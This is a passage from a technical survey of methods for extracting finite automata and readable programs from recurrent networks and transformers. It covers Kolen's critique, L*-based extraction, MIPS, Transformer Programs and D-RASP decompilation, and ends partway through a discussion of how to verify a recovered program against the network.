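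The researchers trained the networks to accept the strings in a formal language, a set of strings defined by a rule, and to reject all others. A language is regular if some finite automaton can recognize it.

### From hidden vectors to states

Parity is a standard example. The network has to accept a string of 0s and 1s if it contains an odd number of 1s. The six-weight network for abs(x − y) can do this if it runs once per symbol and takes its own previous output as x. The version below has 0.98 in place of some of the 1s, because training rarely gives exact values:

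```
s = a + b                       # from the previous step
a = ReLU( 0.98*s - symbol)
b = ReLU(-0.98*s + symbol)
```

The hidden state is the pair (a, b), which starts at (0, 0). The network accepts if a + b is above 0.5 at the end.

| String read so far | a | b | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | low, low |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | low, high |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0 | high, low |
| 11 | 0 | 0.02 | low, low |
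| 100 | 0.96 | 0 | high, low |
| 111 | 0 | 0.98 | low, high |

The last column follows the method that Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, presented in 1991. They divide each neuron's range into q equal parts and treat each combination of parts as a possible state. Here q is 2, so there are four regions, and the network reaches three of them. The next step is to record where each symbol leads:

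| Region | After 0 | After 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | low, high | Reject |
| low, high | high, low | low, low | Accept |
| high, low | high, low | low, low | Accept |

The last two rows have the same entries, so no later input can distinguish them. A standard minimization algorithm merges them, leaving one state for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number:

```
odd = False
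for symbol in string:
    if symbol == 1: odd = not odd
return odd
```

For a harder test, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random automaton with ten states, and didn't look at it. They trained networks on 1,000 strings labelled by that automaton, and three of four runs succeeded. Different values of q gave different extracted automata, many with over 100 states, so they picked the smallest one that kept recurring. It matched the original exactly and so made no mistakes, while the networks made a few, usually on less than 1% of all strings of up to 15 symbols.

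This result is useful for someone who wants to know the language, but it also means that the automaton doesn't describe the network exactly. The same is true of the two-state program for the parity network above. If the network reads a 1 and then 35 zeros, the value of a shrinks to 0.49 and the network rejects a string that it should accept. The program correctly accepts the string, so it fails to predict the network's output.

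### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that the extracted states may come from the researcher rather than the network. A hidden state can vary continuously, and the researcher has to decide how to divide it into regions.

His first example is a network with three hidden neurons that runs without input. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and after 50 they had spread over everything the network could reach. However small the regions are, each one contains points that eventually behave differently. The next state of an extracted machine would therefore seem random, although the network is deterministic.

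Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" or "l" depending on whether it is in the right or left half of the circle. Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Over wheels of many speeds, these records form a language that a machine with a stack can recognize but a finite automaton cannot. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, even a stack is not enough. The wheel hasn't changed, so the complexity must come from the way the observer divides the circle.

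The comparison with the wheel is imperfect because the observer supplies every symbol in the wheel's record. A network trained on strings produces its own outputs, so anyone can check whether an automaton predicts them. Kolen's argument therefore mainly challenges the claim that the automaton's states exist inside the network. He accepts that the objection doesn't matter to an engineer who plans to keep only the automaton.

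He also says that an extraction method should treat two states as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. One response was to change the network so that it has clear states to find. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, on the assumption that each hidden vector is a discrete state blurred by noise. Another response was to improve the extraction method. CrySSMEx uses only the network's behaviour, not its weights or layout. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici adapted it for language tasks in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*.

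There is now evidence that ordinary training can produce discrete states without such help. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 neurons on all parity strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton at each stage of training. They gave two strings the same state only if their hidden vectors coincided. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and once a finite number remained, the network could suddenly handle strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

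Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the fact that a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden vector. If two strings need the same output and only one gets it, moving the other's vector closer to the first reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output, so each pair counts as a single state under Kolen's definition. However, merging requires enough training data and small starting weights. Many equivalent states also stayed separate, and the automaton had only two states after it was minimized. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for randomly generated automata, but concede that an automaton may be the wrong description for a network that handles continuous data.

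### Learning an automaton by asking questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) presents a method that avoids choosing the regions in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher. The teacher answers membership queries, about whether a particular string is in the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must also provide a string on which it fails.

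L* distinguishes states by what happens after them, as Kolen wanted. It is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states as follows. Two strings are equivalent if, whenever the same ending is added to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. A language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and its smallest automaton has one state for each class.

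Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but an equivalence query can't be answered directly because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton from the network's hidden vectors and compare it with the one from L*.

Suppose a network accepts a string if the number of 1s is a multiple of three. (Zeros make no difference, so the steps below leave them out.)

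1. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1 and 11. Since 1 and 11 get the same answer, L* proposes two states: "no 1s", which accepts, and "some 1s", which rejects.
2. The rough automaton starts with all hidden vectors in one region. Reading a 1 moves the proposed automaton to its second state, but the rough one has nowhere else to go, so the two disagree. The network rejects 1, as the proposal predicts, which means that the region is too coarse. The method splits it.
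3. The first split is deliberately fine, and in this case it separates the vectors for 1 and 11. The comparison therefore continues to 111. The network accepts 111 and the proposed automaton rejects it, so 111 is a counterexample.
4. L* now also tests what happens when another 1 follows each string.

| String | Network's answer | Answer with another 1 added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | Reject |
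| 1 | Reject | Reject |
| 11 | Reject | Accept |
| 111 | Accept | Reject |

There are three different rows, and the row for 111 matches the row for the empty string. L* correctly proposes three states in a cycle.

If the first split had left 1 and 11 in the same region, the comparison could have ended with the wrong two-state automaton. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network. But the method checks every counterexample on the network itself, so a badly placed boundary can't add states to the final automaton. Every state reflects a difference in how the network treats some strings, which answers much of Kolen's objection.

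### Speed, accuracy and unexpected mistakes

The method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds. For randomly generated languages, Weiss and colleagues set a 30-second limit and recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks.

They also tried the older approach of dividing every neuron's range in two, which gave even the smallest networks 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) possible regions. The extraction was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost none of the 1,000-symbol test strings. On the strings they did cover, they were often over 99% accurate, perhaps only because nearly every hidden vector had its own region.

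Another test used balanced parentheses mixed with letters. A finite automaton can recognize this language only up to a fixed nesting depth. Within 400 seconds, the method reached depth 8 on both networks tested. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples with random strings instead, L* reached only depths 2 and 3. Grouping the hidden vectors into up to 100 clusters gave a flawed automaton for depth 3.

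The most interesting results came from networks that looked perfect. Each network in this table had scored 100% on 2,000 test strings.

| What the network should accept | String it accepted | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | `25.net` | No @ sign |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | `aca11` | No 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
| Lists in square brackets | `[0,F` | No closing bracket |

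For the digits, L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, and a less thorough method would have stopped there. The comparison ran for another 85 seconds before it found the counterexample `aca11`. When time ran out, the automaton had 118 states, although the intended rule needs only seven. The 118-state automaton agreed with the network on every training string and at least 99.9% of the random test strings.

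These mistakes are like the bug in Jane Street's MD5 network, because the intended program is a good but incorrect guess about what the weights compute. The method works worst on networks that have learned something messy. After three minutes on the email network, it had produced a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings. L* treats every answer to a query as exact, so it includes each quirk of the network in the language it learns.

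### Reading rules from the weights, or imitating the outputs

Other researchers extracted if-then rules from feed-forward networks, which process each input in a single pass. Two methods from the University of Wisconsin had quite different aims.

KBANN, which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed around 1990, starts with rules written by an expert. For example, it would turn the rule "sound the alarm if there is smoke and heat" into a neuron with a weight of 4 on each condition and a bias of −6, so the neuron's total is positive only when both conditions hold. KBANN also adds weak connections from other inputs, then trains the network on examples.

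To read the rules back, Towell and Shavlik group similar weights and replace each with the group's average. If training leaves smoke, heat and gas with weights of 4.2, 3.9 and 3.9, the average is 4. With a bias of −6, two conditions are enough and one is not:

```
alarm if at least 2 of (smoke, heat, gas)
```

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s, builds a decision tree from a network without using its weights. The tree is a series of questions about the input that ends in an answer, and the network labels the examples used to grow it. A tree normally runs short of data as it grows, because each question divides the examples into smaller groups, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and have the network label those too. The tree is judged by its match accuracy, often called fidelity, which is the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same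 output.

KBANN's rules describe the network's mechanism, while a TREPAN tree describes only its outputs. The KBANN rule above belongs to a particular neuron, so one can test it by changing that neuron and checking whether the alarm responds as expected. A TREPAN tree would be the same for a clock network and a pizza network that give identical answers, and it could have perfect match accuracy even if none of its questions corresponded to anything inside the network. That accuracy is enough to predict the network's outputs on similar inputs, but it gives no reason to expect the tree and the network to agree on unusual ones.

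The expert's rules give each KBANN neuron a meaning before training begins, an advantage that decompilers for ordinary networks lack. Training may still change a neuron so much that its old name is misleading.

Like TREPAN's trees, automata from L* are built from the network's answers to queries. The hidden vectors only help to find counterexamples.

### When a list of states is the wrong kind of program

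A finite automaton has states but no variables. To check that a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, it needs a different state for each number of a's it might have read, because each requires a different number of b's. The number of a's has no limit, so no finite number of states is enough, whereas a C program can store the count in one integer.

Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn such languages. The networks do this through how their activations move, without a fixed region for each state. For example, an activation that starts at 1, halves with every a and doubles with every b will return to 1 exactly when the numbers of a's and b's match. An extraction method that cuts the activation's range into ten regions will produce a machine that can count to ten at most. Kolen described this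 situation, in which the limit comes from the method rather than the network.

Even regular languages can need impractically many states. An automaton that accepts a string if the 20th symbol from the end is a 1 must store the last 20 symbols, which takes 2<sup>20</sup> states, or about a million. A program could store them in 20 variables, which is one reason to extract code instead, as MIPS does for recurrent networks.

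A large number of possible inputs is also a problem, because every state needs a transition for every symbol. If the inputs are values such as temperatures, the number of symbols can be infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) uses automata that can handle infinite alphabets and builds them from recorded runs of the network.

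### Automata from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates symbol by symbol, so it has no obvious counterpart to an automaton's states. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first simulates the transformer with a continuous machine that has such a state, then applies L* to it. The paper concedes that the state transitions are "more of a 'simulation'" than a true account of how transformers work.

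In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider the intermediate machine unnecessary and apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to transformers, using the activations just before the final weights as the state. They trained three small transformers on each of seven regular languages and recovered the target automaton from 19 of the 21.

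Two of those 19 are less impressive than they sound. None of the three parity transformers worked on strings much longer than the 32 symbols they had trained on, yet the method returned the correct parity automaton for two of them. On strings of 100 symbols, the three extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 49.6% of the last ten positions, which is about chance. Adriaensen and Maene's results support their claim that the method finds the right automaton when a transformer has learned the language, but the method can also find it when the transformer hasn't.

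The method revealed more when they trained transformers only on strings in the language. An automaton usually has a state for strings that have already broken the rule and can't recover. The transformers never saw such strings, and several of the extracted machines lacked this state. A common way of scoring transformers would have hidden the omission, because it ignores everything after the first forbidden symbol.

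*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) reports a similar blind spot in a method for extracting grammars with nested brackets. The original method never tests the network on strings with unbalanced brackets and counts them all as rejected. On a transformer trained to recognize balanced brackets, it produced a two-state automaton. When da Silva and Yovine tested the transformer on unbalanced strings as well, the automaton grew to 53 states, because the transformer didn't treat those strings as the grammar requires.

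Their version needs only the network's yes-or-no answers. It checks each proposed automaton on random samples, which represent strings as trees, and the i-th check uses

```
n = (1/e) * (ln(1/d) + i*ln 2)
```

of them. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first check takes 369 samples. The formula ensures that the method has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of such samples. This is a guarantee that the comparison with hidden vectors can't give, but it says little about rare strings. Random strings also did badly in the parentheses experiment, where the useful counterexamples were deeply nested.

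A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps has a more natural place to keep a state, in the text itself. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained one to follow sequences of rearrangements of five objects. There are 60 possible states and 60 possible moves, and the model writes the new state after each move. Transformers without these steps couldn't do the task on long sequences, and neither could state-space models such as Mamba, a modern type of recurrent network. Older recurrent networks could, but unlike the transformer with written steps, they failed when a test mixed moves from separate training groups.

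Interventions showed that most of the computation happens in the MLP layers. There are 3,600 combinations of a state and a move, 60 of which lead to each new state, and many neurons in the last layers respond mainly to the combinations for one state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the neurons in the final MLP layer to a state this way. The training data gave the states explicitly, so the analysis didn't discover them, but it did locate the automaton's transition table in particular neurons, which L* can't do.

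Other work, like KBANN, goes in the opposite direction. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) initializes a state-space model from a learned automaton instead of random weights.

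## Extracting readable programs

Because an automaton can need impractically many states, other researchers extract code with variables and formulas instead.

### From hidden states to formulas

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which automatically turns a small recurrent network into Python code. MIPS first searches for the simplest network design that does a task perfectly, then simplifies the resulting network further. When the inputs are symbols or whole numbers, the hidden states tend to form clusters, often on a regular grid, so MIPS can label each cluster with a few whole numbers or bits. These labels serve as coordinates for the states of an automaton. Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that reproduces the automaton's transition table.

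A network that adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each per step from right to left, only has to store whether to carry a 1. Its hidden states could therefore form two clusters, labelled 0 for no carry and 1 for a carry.

| Carry | Digits a and b | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Both 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Both 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | One 0, one 1 | 0 | 1 |
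| 1 | Both 1 | 1 | 1 |

Symbolic regression could then find these formulas, in which `&` means "and", `|` means "or", and `^` means "one but not both":

```
output = a ^ b ^ carry
carry  = (a & b) | (carry & (a ^ b))
```

Although an automaton with two states hardly needs a formula, a formula can save a lot of space when there are thousands of states.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, and GPT-4, which wrote code from a description of each task, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and newer models write much better code. It also wasn't a comparison of two decompilers, since GPT-4 saw only the task descriptions and its code couldn't explain how any network worked.

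MIPS relies on hidden states that form neat clusters, which is less common in transformers.

### Networks trained to be readable

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer during training so that they could convert it directly into Python afterwards. In these networks, called Transformer Programs, the residual stream is a list of named variables instead of a running total. Each attention head follows a matching rule, such as "find positions with the same token", and either copies a value from one position or adds up the values from all matching positions. Each MLP is a lookup table. Every variable adds to the score of each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

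Gradient descent works by making small changes, so it can't choose directly between two variables. Training therefore starts with mixtures, in which a head might read 60% of one variable and 40% of another. Lowering a setting called the temperature during training pushes each mixture towards a single choice.

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks to see how much the restrictions hurt performance. The table gives results for the best network on five of those tasks.

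| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Checking two types of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Addition with place markers | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

More training examples with a better mix of number lengths, together with a small change to the network, raised the score for addition to 58.5%. A version that also had more attention heads and a different training length reached 76.3%. Moving from mixtures to single choices was still a problem. In one run, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of its sums completely right, but the code extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. Further training at lower temperatures brought the final score to 56.1%.

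The restrictions also limit what a network of a given size can compute. Lee and colleagues' handwritten addition program passes carries from one layer to the next, so it needs n + 2 layers to add n-digit numbers. They don't claim that this is the minimum.

People can read an extracted program to find out why it fails. One network learned to report how often each value appears in a list, and it got every test example right. But it answered 6 when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example had needed one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs.

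Code can also be too long to understand. The programs for ranking values by frequency have over 2,000 lines. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s, but in choosing the second value, this count lowered the score of 3, the right answer, by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4 again. Lee and colleagues could explain this mistake but not the whole ranking algorithm.

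In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) restrict the network more tightly, using a design they call the Discrete Transformer. Every variable is one number, every attention head copies a number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines only two numbers. To extract a program, they test whether each head always attends to the position a fixed distance back, or always to the largest or smallest recent value. They then use symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP.

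One of their networks learned to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. With two identical variables merged, the extracted code is:

```
v      = (prev - 0.41) * (now - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*v + 0.17*now + 0.17*prev
```

This runs correctly but is hard to read. Multiplying it out and rounding gives `now + prev - 2*now*prev`, which is easy to check for all four combinations of bits.

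The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, and MIPS was perfect on 21. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules don't fit into a formula with standard operators, so these results are little evidence of performance on harder cases. Their method also works on five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. They acknowledge that their networks may need more layers as inputs get longer, because each operation combines so few values.

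### Translating an ordinary transformer

Neither design helps with a transformer already trained in the usual way. Huang and colleagues work with small GPT-2-style transformers and do not restrict how the models are trained. They first translate each one into an equivalent program, however long, and then shorten it.

The program is in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that works more like a transformer. A RASP selector is a grid of ones and zeros, while a D-RASP selector contains scores that go through softmax, as in an attention head. D-RASP also has a `project` operation, which turns a variable into scores for the next token. If no simple rule describes an operation, the program can include a matrix instead.

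The translation starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position's number. In the network, the residual stream begins as the sum of an embedding for each. An attention score multiplies the streams at two positions, so it expands like (a + b)(c + d) into four terms. Each term becomes a `select` line that compares token with token, token with position, position with token, or position with position.

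Multiplying the embedding and attention weights gives a matrix for each line of the program, with a row for every possible token or position. These matrices don't use the network's internal dimensions, so nobody has to work out what directions in them mean. Olah exempted transformers without MLP layers from that requirement for much the same reason. MLPs are harder to translate because they aren't linear. D-RASP represents each one as a function, `element_wise_op`, which may still need explaining.

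Layer normalization is another obstacle. Before a layer reads the residual stream, layer normalization subtracts the average of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The division mixes contributions that the translation needs to keep separate. For example, (1, −1) and (3, −3) each normalize to (1, −1), and those results add up to (2, −2). Adding the original vectors first gives (4, −4), which normalizes to (1, −1) instead.

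Huang and colleagues therefore assume that they can divide by a constant instead without noticeably changing what the network does. They prove that the program and the network always give the same output if this assumption holds exactly. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance. But fine-tuning also slightly changes the model being explained.

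The translated program is very long because each head makes a new version of every earlier variable. With four heads, there are five times as many variables after the attention layer. Splitting the MLP into a separate function for each variable then doubles the number, so every layer multiplies it by ten. A four-layer network starts with 2 variables and ends with 20,000. In the last layer, each head compares all pairs of the 2,000 existing variables, which takes 4 million lines per head. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

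### Making the program shorter

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program by pruning in stages. They put a gate on each connection between parts of the network and train the gates to close wherever closing them hardly affects the output. A closed gate replaces the connection's activations with a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Closing one connection can remove a very large number of lines from the program. They then do the same for individual paths through the network, and finally for the terms of each attention score.

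Next, they try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. The primitive `k==q` gives a high score where the key, k, equals the query, q, and `k==q-1` picks out the previous position. (The query comes from the position that attends, and the key from the position it attends to.) Another primitive, "harden", sets the largest number in a list to 1 and the rest to 0. If no primitive works, they simplify the matrix, or show which inputs to the function lead to which outputs, and leave the interpretation to a person.

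People still have to do much of this work. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions, so even a short program can contain large grids of numbers.

### Two recovered programs

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The four-layer network's 16,201,616 lines came down to three, shown here without the special treatment of start and end markers:

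```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean there is no selector, so attention spreads evenly over all the tokens so far. The average gives each letter's share of those tokens. For "babcb", `a1` contains three times as much b as a or c. The second line uses these shares as the scores, so b scores highest. A one-layer network trained on the same task started with 56 lines and gave essentially the same program, so the extra layers did not produce a more complicated algorithm.

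Another network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. Its program, again slightly simplified, is:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2    = project(op=(favour the end marker))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
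```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has copied the first two numbers. The first two lines record which token came before each position:

| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token is 23, so the third line looks for a position where `a1` is 23. The fourth line fetches the token there, 6, which is the next number to copy. After the last number, there is nothing left to fetch, and the sixth line makes the program output the end marker.

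This is the algorithm of an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models. The line for `s2` describes the matching step that the early attribution graphs left out in the "Aunt Sally" example. The program also shows why the list must not contain repeats. If 23 appeared twice, followed by 6 the first time and 8 the second, attention would split between 6 and 8.

For lists in which single numbers may repeat but pairs may not, one network learned to use the two preceding tokens as well. Its program compares groups of three tokens, so it needs a variable with an entry for every possible group.

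The program for brackets nested up to four deep also uses averages. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far. There is only one start marker, so its share is 1 divided by the length of the text, and the program can count in units of that share. It allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four units. Gao and colleagues' sparse model used a plain average for nested lists, so it wrongly treated long nested lists as simple ones.

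### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they chose the network that did best on long inputs and counted it as generalizing if it got at least about 90% of the longest ones right. They counted decompilation as successful if a program had a match accuracy of at least 90%.

| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Did not generalize |
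|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The three algorithmic tasks without generalization were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeats.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. The restrictions are meant to exclude programs that a transformer can run but would struggle to learn, such as those that need different weights for each input length.

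*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved a version of the idea for C-RASP, a language based on counting tokens and comparing the counts. The theorem covers tasks such as finding the more common of two symbols. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes an idealized form of training. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive theory of length generalization its authors know of, but says there is no general way to calculate the bounds it implies.

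These theories identify tasks that transformers can learn to do at any length, but they don't show that a trained network runs the short program. The decompiled programs are much more direct evidence that it does, at least for small networks that each do one task.

### Is the network or the method to blame?

Huang and colleagues argue that a network that doesn't generalize probably doesn't run a short program, so nobody should expect to decompile it. They describe the method's failures as a "scientific insight" about transformers, not a fault in the method. But the method would also fail if the network did run a short program but the method couldn't find it.

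One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They took six networks that were almost perfect on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and tried to extract a program that matched each network only on inputs up to length 50. This worked for three of them, so those three did have an extractable program for short inputs, and the original attempt failed because it also had to match their behaviour on long ones. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once they made layer normalization linear.

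Pruning provides some evidence that the networks that resisted decompilation perform messy computations. Most of them needed a large share of their connections, even with the original layer normalization. However, this doesn't rule out a simple computation spread over many parts.

The method's failures on five languages are harder to dismiss because the networks generalized, scoring 100% at every length. In each case, it couldn't decompile the network because it couldn't make layer normalization linear.

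| Language | Which strings belong to it |
|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | Strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row |
| D3 | Balanced brackets nested up to three deep |
| (aaaa)* | Strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four |
| (abab)* | "abab" repeated any number of times |
| {0,1,2}\*02\* | Strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |

The last language fits the paper's account best. C-RASP can't express it, so the theory predicts that no short program works at every length. According to the paper, the network may have scored 100% only because the test was too easy. A hard test would put a long run of 2s after the last 0 or 1, but such runs are rare in random strings. If the three symbols are equally likely, ten 2s in a row at a given place occur about once in 59,000 cases.

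D3, the language of brackets nested at most three deep, is different because it has a short program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether C-RASP can express a regular language, and bracket languages with any fixed nesting limit pass it. Huang and colleagues also decompiled the networks for depths 2, 4 and 12. The failure to decompile the depth-3 network must therefore be due to that network or to the method.

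Short D-RASP programs also exist for (aaaa)* and (abab)*. A program can look up the position of the start marker and check whether its distance from the current position is a multiple of four. The networks may do something more complicated, or they may run a simple algorithm that uses layer normalization, which the method would miss because D-RASP has no operation for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail on a network that does run a short program, but consider this uncommon.

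The link between generalization and decompilation also looked weaker when the researchers repeated the training. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. Of the 80 networks, they decompiled 56, and 56 generalized, but not the same 56. At least three networks, all trained to copy lists with unique pairs, generalized but could not be decompiled, while at least three others were decompiled but did not generalize. A network can run a short program that is wrong on long inputs, so there is no reason to expect a perfect link.

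A more direct test would use networks that are known to run a short program but that generalize badly or rely on layer normalization by design. If the method recovered those programs, its failures on other networks would be much stronger evidence that they contain no such program.

Producing no program is sometimes the right result, because an extracted program can describe the intended rule instead of what the network does. The method based on L* returned a correct automaton for parity from transformers that had not learned to handle long strings. Decompilation to D-RASP avoided this error by producing no program for the parity network.

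### What a 90% match leaves out

The measure is strict because the program and the network must agree on every token of the answer. If a copied list has 50 tokens and errors are independent, a 90% match means that about 99.8% of the tokens agree. In Lee and colleagues' tests, scoring whole answers instead of individual tokens lowered the score for addition from 75% to 3%.

When a network is at least 90% accurate, any correct program for the task will match it at least 90% of the time, even if the programmer has never seen the weights. A high match rate alone therefore can't show that a program describes the network's mechanism. The better evidence is that Huang and colleagues obtained their program by removing parts of the network, but this evidence is limited because they also train constants and new MLP functions to reproduce the original outputs.

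Substituting primitives to make programs easier to read makes some of them less accurate. The match fell from 94% to 86% in one program for counting from one number to another, and from 92% to 80% in a program that finds the majority in three interleaved strings. Both programs dropped below the 90% threshold as a result. The average match stayed at 95%.

A random sample also provides little evidence about rare inputs. Jane Street's MD5 network outputs 0 for almost everything, so `return 0` would match it on practically any random text but miss the only case that matters, where the output isn't 0.

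### The distance to a language model

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By the same counting rule, its first D-RASP program would have about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it works only if the network can do without most of its connections.

Large vocabularies are also a problem. A matrix that compares tokens with tokens has about 20,000 entries for a task with 150 tokens, but about 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000. The program for copying lists with unique pairs uses groups of three tokens, and there are 4,096 such groups with 16 symbols but more than 10<sup>14</sup> with GPT-2's vocabulary. The method also doesn't yet cover the position encodings of newer language models, which differ from GPT-2's.

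Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that a model contains short programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as their main example. To extract such a program, researchers would have to prune the model on a chosen set of inputs, and the program might not describe the model on other inputs.

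Language models might help interpret the matrices and functions that people still interpret by hand. A language model wrote Python functions for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, but these described only the conditions under which a weight mattered, whereas a line of D-RASP has to specify what the operation computes.

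## Checking whether the recovered program is the right one

A recovered program can match a network on every tested input and still be the wrong program. Researchers can check it in several ways, which differ in how much work they take and which mistakes they catch.

### Four tests

| Test | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on a sample of inputs | One run of the network and of the program per input | Rare inputs, and how the network gets its answers |
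| Same outputs on all inputs | Time that can double with each extra neuron or bit of input | How the network gets its answers |
| Same response to interventions | A mapping from the program's variables to activations, and many more runs | Combinations nobody tried, and rival programs that pass under another mapping |
| A proof | Expert work, plus the time to check each step | Anything outside the statement it proves |

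The tests run from weakest to strongest, but the order isn't strict. Researchers usually intervene on only a sample of inputs, so they can miss a rare mismatch that checking the output for every input would catch.

Suppose the inputs to the six-weight network for abs(x − y) are whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 equally likely pairs. Someone proposes a program that is right for every pair except x = 37 and y = 73. Each random test has a 0.9999 chance of missing that pair, so the chance of missing it 10,000 times in a row is

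```
0.9999^10000 = 0.37
```

The wrong program passes more than a third of the time. It takes about 30,000 random tests to reduce this to 5%. For rarer disagreements, 10,000 tests are almost useless:

| How often program and network disagree | Chance of passing 10,000 random tests |
|---|---|
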